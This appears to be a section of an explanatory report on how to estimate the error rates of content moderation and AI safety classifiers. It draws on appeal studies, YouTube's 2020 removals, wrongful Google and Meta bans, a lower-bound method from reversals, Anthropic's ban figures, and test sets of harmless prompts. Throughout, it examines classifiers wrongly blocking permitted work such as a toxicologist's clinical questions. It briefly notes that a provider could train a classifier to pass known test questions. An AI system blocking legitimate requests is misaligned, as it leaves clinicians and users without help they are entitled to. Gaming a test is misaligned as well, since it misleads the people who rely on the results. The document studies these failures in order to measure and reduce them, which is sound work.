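How much a flag proves depends on how often flags are wrong, and the error rates in the toxicologist's case are only examples. Social media companies have handled appeals for much longer than AI providers, and some publish the results. Their experience shows several ways an appeal can fail, but it is a weaker guide to how many decisions are wrong, because most people never appeal.

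### An experiment on appeal designs

People don't necessarily find a system fairer because it lets them appeal. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on moderation decisions that went against the user, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms of appeal led participants to rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control.

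Besides contesting the decision itself, some participants objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency or the purpose of moderating content at all. According to *AppealMod* (2023), a later study of appeals on Reddit, participants who could add an explanation used it to defend their behaviour and supply context. Many users don't know what would persuade a moderator, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggested a structured form that tells them what the reviewer will consider. A form for the hospital could ask whether the patient had already swallowed the drugs and which outside record confirms it.

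The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. Opinions can also be too favourable. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that control settings made social media users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. A provider that judged its appeals by a satisfaction survey might therefore get good results even if appealing had no effect.

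### YouTube's removals in 2020

When the pandemic kept many of its reviewers from working normally, YouTube let software remove videos that a person would usually have checked first. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes this as a choice between removing too little and removing too much, and the company chose to remove too much. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

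Reports differ on how many videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of the year. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. The difference hardly affects the comparison.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
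| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | About 3 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | About 0.7 per cent | 1.4 per cent |

Appeals became twice as likely to succeed, but the share of removals that people appealed barely changed, so anyone tracking only the appeal rate would have missed the increase.

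The most likely explanation is that software made more mistakes without people to check it. YouTube expected this and acknowledged that its automated decisions are sometimes less accurate than human ones. But it also put extra staff on appeals, and they may have reviewed more cases or granted appeals more readily.

Appeals were a poor replacement for the missing human review. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. Without that review, appeals restored only 161,000. Many uploaders may not have cared enough to appeal, since 42 per cent of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

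YouTube limited the damage by usually issuing no strike, the penalty that counts towards losing a channel, when no person had reviewed the removal. It made an exception when it was very confident that the video broke its rules. An AI provider could likewise block a doctor's question at once but not count the flag towards a suspension until a person had reviewed it. For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), that person would have to be someone the customer allows to read its logs.

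### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in California, whom news reports call only Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals because the boy had an infection. According to Gizmodo, his wife uploaded the pictures to the medical provider's message system, a doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". It later rejected his appeal.

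Google had also reported the pictures to the American clearing house for child abuse reports. About ten months later, Mark learned that the San Francisco police had investigated him. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that the police concluded "no crime occurred". Google still did not restore the account, which held more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Mark also lost his phone plan, because Google supplied it.

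Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes a follow-up article by The New York Times, which had made Mark's case public in August 2022. The article describes two separate cases in which software flagged a father's medical photographs and human moderators then agreed that they broke Google's rules. Google deleted both accounts even though the police had found no crime.

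The moderators had the picture, but the reason for taking it was in the messages to the doctor. An appeal therefore needs to let users submit evidence from outside the flagged item, and the reviewer must be willing to change the decision because of it. Google now says it notifies users when it disables an account and tells them how to appeal. Those steps alone would not have helped Mark, because he had already received a notice and appealed.

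A hospital could run into the same problem even under ZDR, because OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse and has people review them. If a paediatrician attached a photograph of a child's rash, the reviewer might see the image without the chart that explained it.

Nobody outside Google can tell how common such mistakes are. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) gives totals of more than 600,000 reports and more than 270,000 disabled accounts for 2021, but these do not separate parents like Mark from abusers.

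### The Instagram bans of 2025

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta was wrongly banning their Instagram and Facebook accounts, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Some of the people who complained may have deserved their bans, so the number of complaints is not the number of mistakes.

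Meta admitted that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. However, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, the BBC reported that Meta often overturned bans when the BBC asked about individual cases. Meta had either missed these mistakes in its ordinary appeals process or not reached them yet.

A slow appeal could do as much harm as the ban. Talon Doak, a music producer in Calgary, told CTV News that Meta disabled his business account on 26 April. He appealed immediately, and Meta told him to expect an answer in one or two days, but about 130 days later he had heard nothing. An undecided appeal cannot count as a reversal, so a company that decides appeals slowly can look more accurate than it is.

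A reinstated account can also be suspended again. CTV News reports that Yassmine Boussihmed, a Dutch shop owner, lost an account with more than 5,000 followers. Meta reinstated her accounts after the BBC sent questions, then suspended her personal one again five minutes later. A provider that lifts a hospital's suspension should also remove the flags that caused it, or its software may suspend the hospital again.

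Publicity has helped other users too. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's software suspended Native Americans' accounts because it did not accept surnames such as Brown Eyes as real. Many appealed, but Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press. The hospital could hardly show a journalist its evidence, which is a patient's record.

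### Who appeals and who does not

The share of appeals that succeed usually differs from the share of all decisions that are wrong, because the people who appeal are rarely typical of everyone affected.

Suppose two providers each ban 100,000 accounts, receive 4,000 appeals and reverse 400 bans, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The first wrongly banned 500 people, 80 per cent of whom appealed, while the second wrongly banned 10,000, only 4 per cent of whom appealed. Both would publish the same figures, including a 10 per cent success rate for appeals, although the second wrongly banned 20 times as many people.

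An innocent person has more reason to appeal than a guilty one, which pushes the success rate of appeals above the error rate of all decisions. But innocent people also give up. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro and colleagues worked with people from groups that moderation had harmed, who wanted better communication and someone to represent them. The Integrity Institute says in its *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that most people whose accounts Meta disables get little or no explanation and generally cannot reach a human reviewer. Carolina Are describes similar barriers for activists, sex educators and others who appealed to Instagram and TikTok in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*.

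The design of the appeal form can also change the success rate, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. *AppealMod* tested a system that asked Reddit users for more information before a moderator saw their appeal. Moderators then read only 30 per cent of the appeals but granted about as many as before. The success rate among the appeals they read would therefore have been roughly three times as high.

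In that community, most people who dropped out would probably have lost. A toxicologist on a night shift might drop out of a similar process because she has no time to fill in the form.

### Reversals as a lower bound on mistakes

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, use appeal records to calculate the smallest number of mistakes that fits the company's own records. They do not try to estimate the total from the people who appealed.

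Let D be the number of removals in some group, such as all the posts one classifier removed in one country in March. Let F be the number of those removals that were wrong, which nobody knows, and R the number the company reversed on appeal. If every reversal corrects a different wrong removal, then

R ≤ F

Some reversals may not be real corrections. The company might restore a post out of goodwill, for example, or by mistake. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

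F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Dividing by D gives the smallest possible error rate:

F ÷ D ≥ (1 − ε)R ÷ D

Suppose the company promised in advance that at most a share b of its removals would be wrong. If the right-hand side is larger than b, the company broke that promise.

The paper gives an invented example in which a company makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 of them, and has a target of at most 3 per cent wrong. If all the reversals were real corrections, at least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong. The target allowed 30,000 mistakes, so the company could defend itself only by showing that at least 17,000 of the reversals, or about 36.2 per cent, were not real corrections.

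Any mistakes that people never appealed would only add to F, so counting them could not overturn this result. The company also doesn't have to wait for slow appeals, because it has missed the target once the 30,001st real correction arrives, at about 64 per cent of the final total.

The calculation does need several assumptions:

- Every reversal belongs to a removal in the group, and no removal counts twice. A reversal in April of a post removed in March counts towards March.
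- The second reviewer had the same evidence, rules and standard as the original decision. If the user supplied new evidence, the review was a new decision and doesn't count.
- The company can put a reasonable limit on ε.
- The company set the target for this group before it knew the results.

"Wrong" here means wrong under the company's own rules. Fable 5's early fallbacks on ordinary blood tests, for example, would not count as mistakes.

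The method can show that a company missed its target, but it cannot show that the company met it. A company could reduce R by rejecting more appeals, without correcting anything. If users can appeal only 2 per cent of the decisions in a group, even reversing all of those decisions would not contradict a 3 per cent target. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report such a group as "uninformative" instead of giving it a clean result.

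Comparing the number of reversals with the results of an audit, in which experts check a random sample of decisions, is a poor test of the quality of those decisions. Suppose the audit produces an upper limit on the number of mistakes, and this limit is too low at most 2.5 per cent of the time. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, the reversals can exceed the limit only when it is too low. This therefore happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time, even if the moderation is terrible, because worse moderation also raises the limit. If the reversals do exceed the limit, the company should suspect the audit or its records. To test the quality of its decisions, it needs a target that doesn't change with the results.

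EU law does not require companies to commit to such a target beforehand, though the Digital Services Act makes them publish accuracy figures. They might even define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, in which case reversals could never show the figure to be wrong.

The paper is theoretical and does not test its method on real records, though there would be plenty to use. It cites European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. Those totals combine many companies and rules, so they cannot be used to test any one company's target.

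### When no reviewer has read the prompt

Appeals are most useful for identifying wrong decisions when a reviewer can look at the same text as the classifier. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider cannot read the prompt, so a successful appeal may not show that the classifier was wrong.

Suppose a provider suspends 100,000 accounts and reverses 1,000 of the suspensions. It reverses 700 by default because it has no evidence, 200 because customers send outside records such as a hospital admission, and 100 after a reviewer reads the original prompts. Only the last 100 clearly count as wrong decisions, so the reversals show that at least 0.1 per cent of suspensions were wrong, rather than the 1 per cent implied by the total. The 700 defaults don't show what the users typed, and the 200 outside records are new evidence.

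The toxicologist's own appeal could fall among the 200. If a reviewer clears her because of the admission record, the paper's definition treats that as a new decision made with better information, even though she would reasonably say that the provider had been wrong about her. The reversal would count as correcting a wrong decision if the reviewer read her prompt, checked it against the signed receipt and found that the clinical exemption covered it without any outside record.

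The minimum remains valid even when reviewers reject appeals. If they uphold hundreds of mistaken suspensions because they cannot read the prompts, R is smaller and the minimum is further below the true figure.

A provider could make its figures much more useful by publishing the three kinds of reversal separately, as Appeals Centre Europe already does with its defaults. An AI provider should also separate appeals it rejected after reading the prompt from those it rejected because it could not read the prompt.

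### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals for four consecutive half-years. The first set is in *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages below come from rounded totals, so small differences between them mean little.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
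| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 per cent | 4.2 per cent | 0.14 per cent |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 0.14 per cent |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 per cent | 10.6 per cent | 0.37 per cent |

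In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. Appeals grew at about the same rate, but reversals grew almost 25-fold.

A more demanding appeal form could have tripled the success rate, as it seems to have done on Reddit, but it would not have raised the number of reversals per ban, which also tripled. Based on the totals, that could be because Anthropic made more mistakes, its reviewers became more willing to reverse bans, or a larger share of wrongly banned people appealed. YouTube also expanded enforcement quickly in 2020, and its success rates rose while the share of people appealing stayed flat, which makes the first explanation plausible.

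If all 42,000 reversals were real corrections of bans from those six months, at least 0.37 per cent of the bans were wrong, or about one in 270. Suppose Anthropic had promised in advance that no more than 0.1 per cent would be wrong, or 11,400 bans. It would have missed that target unless more than 73 per cent of the reversals were not real corrections. If the target had been 0.5 per cent, or 57,000 bans, the reversals could not have shown whether Anthropic met it.

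The true number of mistaken bans could be much higher than 42,000. It would be about 1.2 million if the 10.6 per cent success rate applied to every ban, but nobody knows whether the 96.5 per cent of bans without an appeal were as likely to be wrong as the rest.

Timing is another difficulty, because some of the appeals and reversals Anthropic reports for each half-year may concern bans from an earlier one. Some of the 2026 reversals, for example, could well concern the 1.45 million bans from late 2025. Adding the four periods together reduces this problem, because only bans from before July 2024 then fall outside the count. The total is 46,200 reversals for 14.64 million bans, or 0.32 per cent.

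The bans also have very different causes. Anthropic's listed grounds include its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic mentioned only the usage policy in its figures for early 2025 and added the other grounds in the next set. It may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may have just described the same count more fully. Someone banned for apparently living in an unsupported country might win an appeal by proving they live in a supported one, without anyone reading a prompt. Some of the 42,000 reversals may therefore have nothing to do with safety classifiers.

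A large number of fake accounts could hide a high error rate among real users. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million bans hit accounts that spammers had created in bulk, and the spammers never appealed. All 42,000 reversals would then come from the other 1.4 million bans, giving those a minimum error rate of 3 per cent, about eight times the overall figure.

The figures are least informative about customers like the hospital. Banning its account would add one to the total, just as banning a student's would, even if 3,000 staff lost access. The toxicologist's blocked questions would not appear, because Anthropic counts banned accounts here, not blocked requests or fallbacks. The totals also combine accounts whose conversations Anthropic keeps with accounts whose prompts it deletes, so they can't show whether appeals succeed less often when the reviewer has nothing to read.

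### Testing the classifier with harmless requests

Researchers can measure a classifier's mistakes directly without reading any customer's prompts. They write or collect requests that experts agree are harmless, send them to the classifier and calculate the share it blocks, which is the false-positive rate.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lost in Moderation* with five commercial services that detect hate speech. They sent more than five million queries, mostly drawn from four existing collections of text, without access to the services' inner workings. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the harmless texts in one collection, 17.1 per cent in another and 41.1 per cent in a third. A provider could therefore make its error rate on harmless texts look about seven times lower by publishing only the first figure instead of the last.

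An average can also hide a serious failure on one subject. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service labelled 385 as toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The researchers also tested whether swapping one group's name for another in otherwise identical sentences changed the score.

These tests are from 2024 and concern hate speech, so the rates don't apply to today's biology classifiers, but the method does. A hospital association could write 2,000 questions about invented poisoned patients. If the classifier blocked 60 of them, the false-positive rate would be 3 per cent, with a margin of error from about 2.3 to 3.8 per cent. The association could then change "has swallowed" to "will swallow" and see whether the classifier's decisions change.

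Invented questions are usually tidier than real ones and may lack the misspellings, long earlier conversation or 20-page chart that set off a real block. If the provider considers an account's history, a new test account may also get different results from a hospital's. A provider that knows the questions can train its classifier to pass them, so the association would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

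The provider would also have to agree not to ban the test account, because thousands of questions about lethal doses in one afternoon would look like an attack.

### Asking customers to donate blocked prompts

Some customers may agree to share a few real prompts, which would avoid the problem of tidy questions. The provider should select them by drawing blocked requests at random from its list of request identifiers and asking each customer for the matching text. If customers chose which prompts to donate, they would pick the classifier's most obvious mistakes. A signed receipt would let the experts check that the customer had not edited the text.

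Some customers will still refuse. Suppose the provider asks for 1,000 blocked prompts, customers release 400, and experts judge 300 of those harmless. It is tempting to report that 75 per cent of the blocks hit harmless requests. But the 600 missing prompts could all be dangerous or all be harmless, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere between

300 ÷ 1,000 = 30 per cent and (300 + 600) ÷ 1,000 = 90 per cent

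If customers released 900 prompts and experts judged 675 of them harmless, that would again be 75 per cent of the released prompts, but the range would narrow to between 67.5 and 77.5 per cent. Persuading customers to release their prompts therefore matters more than asking for a larger sample.

The prompts that matter most to the toxicologist are the most likely to be missing. Hospitals and law firms have the strictest duties of confidentiality, and an unconscious patient cannot consent to donating a prompt. Redaction would let more hospitals and law firms take part, but it could mislead the experts, as it can mislead an appeal reviewer.

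### Auditing inside the customer's systems

The hospital could instead let an auditor read a random sample of blocked requests on its own computers and take away only the totals. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would make this easier because the customer already stores its prompts and answers. The auditor would need the provider's full rules and their own toxicologist to help apply them.

Such an audit covers the long conversations and attached charts that a test set leaves out. The auditor can also look at requests the classifier let through, but would learn little from a small sample. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

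Customers who keep no logs could not take part, and most small clinics could not spare the staff. Attackers would be unlikely to volunteer. The results would therefore describe well-run hospitals better than the provider's customers in general. A hospital could also hide embarrassing conversations unless the auditor drew the sample from the provider's list of request identifiers and checked the text against the receipts.

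The auditor may also share the provider's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the classifier, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the audit will find few errors and the appeals will produce few reversals. This would be easier to notice if two auditors who had not trained together judged the same requests separately.

For the toxicologist, the most useful result would be the share of harmless questions that the classifier flags on wards like hers. The earlier calculation used a rate of 30 per cent, at which a question flagged once has only about a 0.03 per cent chance of being dangerous. If an audit of several hospitals found a rate of 2 per cent, that chance would be nearly 0.5 per cent. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the provider could justify keeping a single block at the 2 per cent rate but not at 30 per cent.
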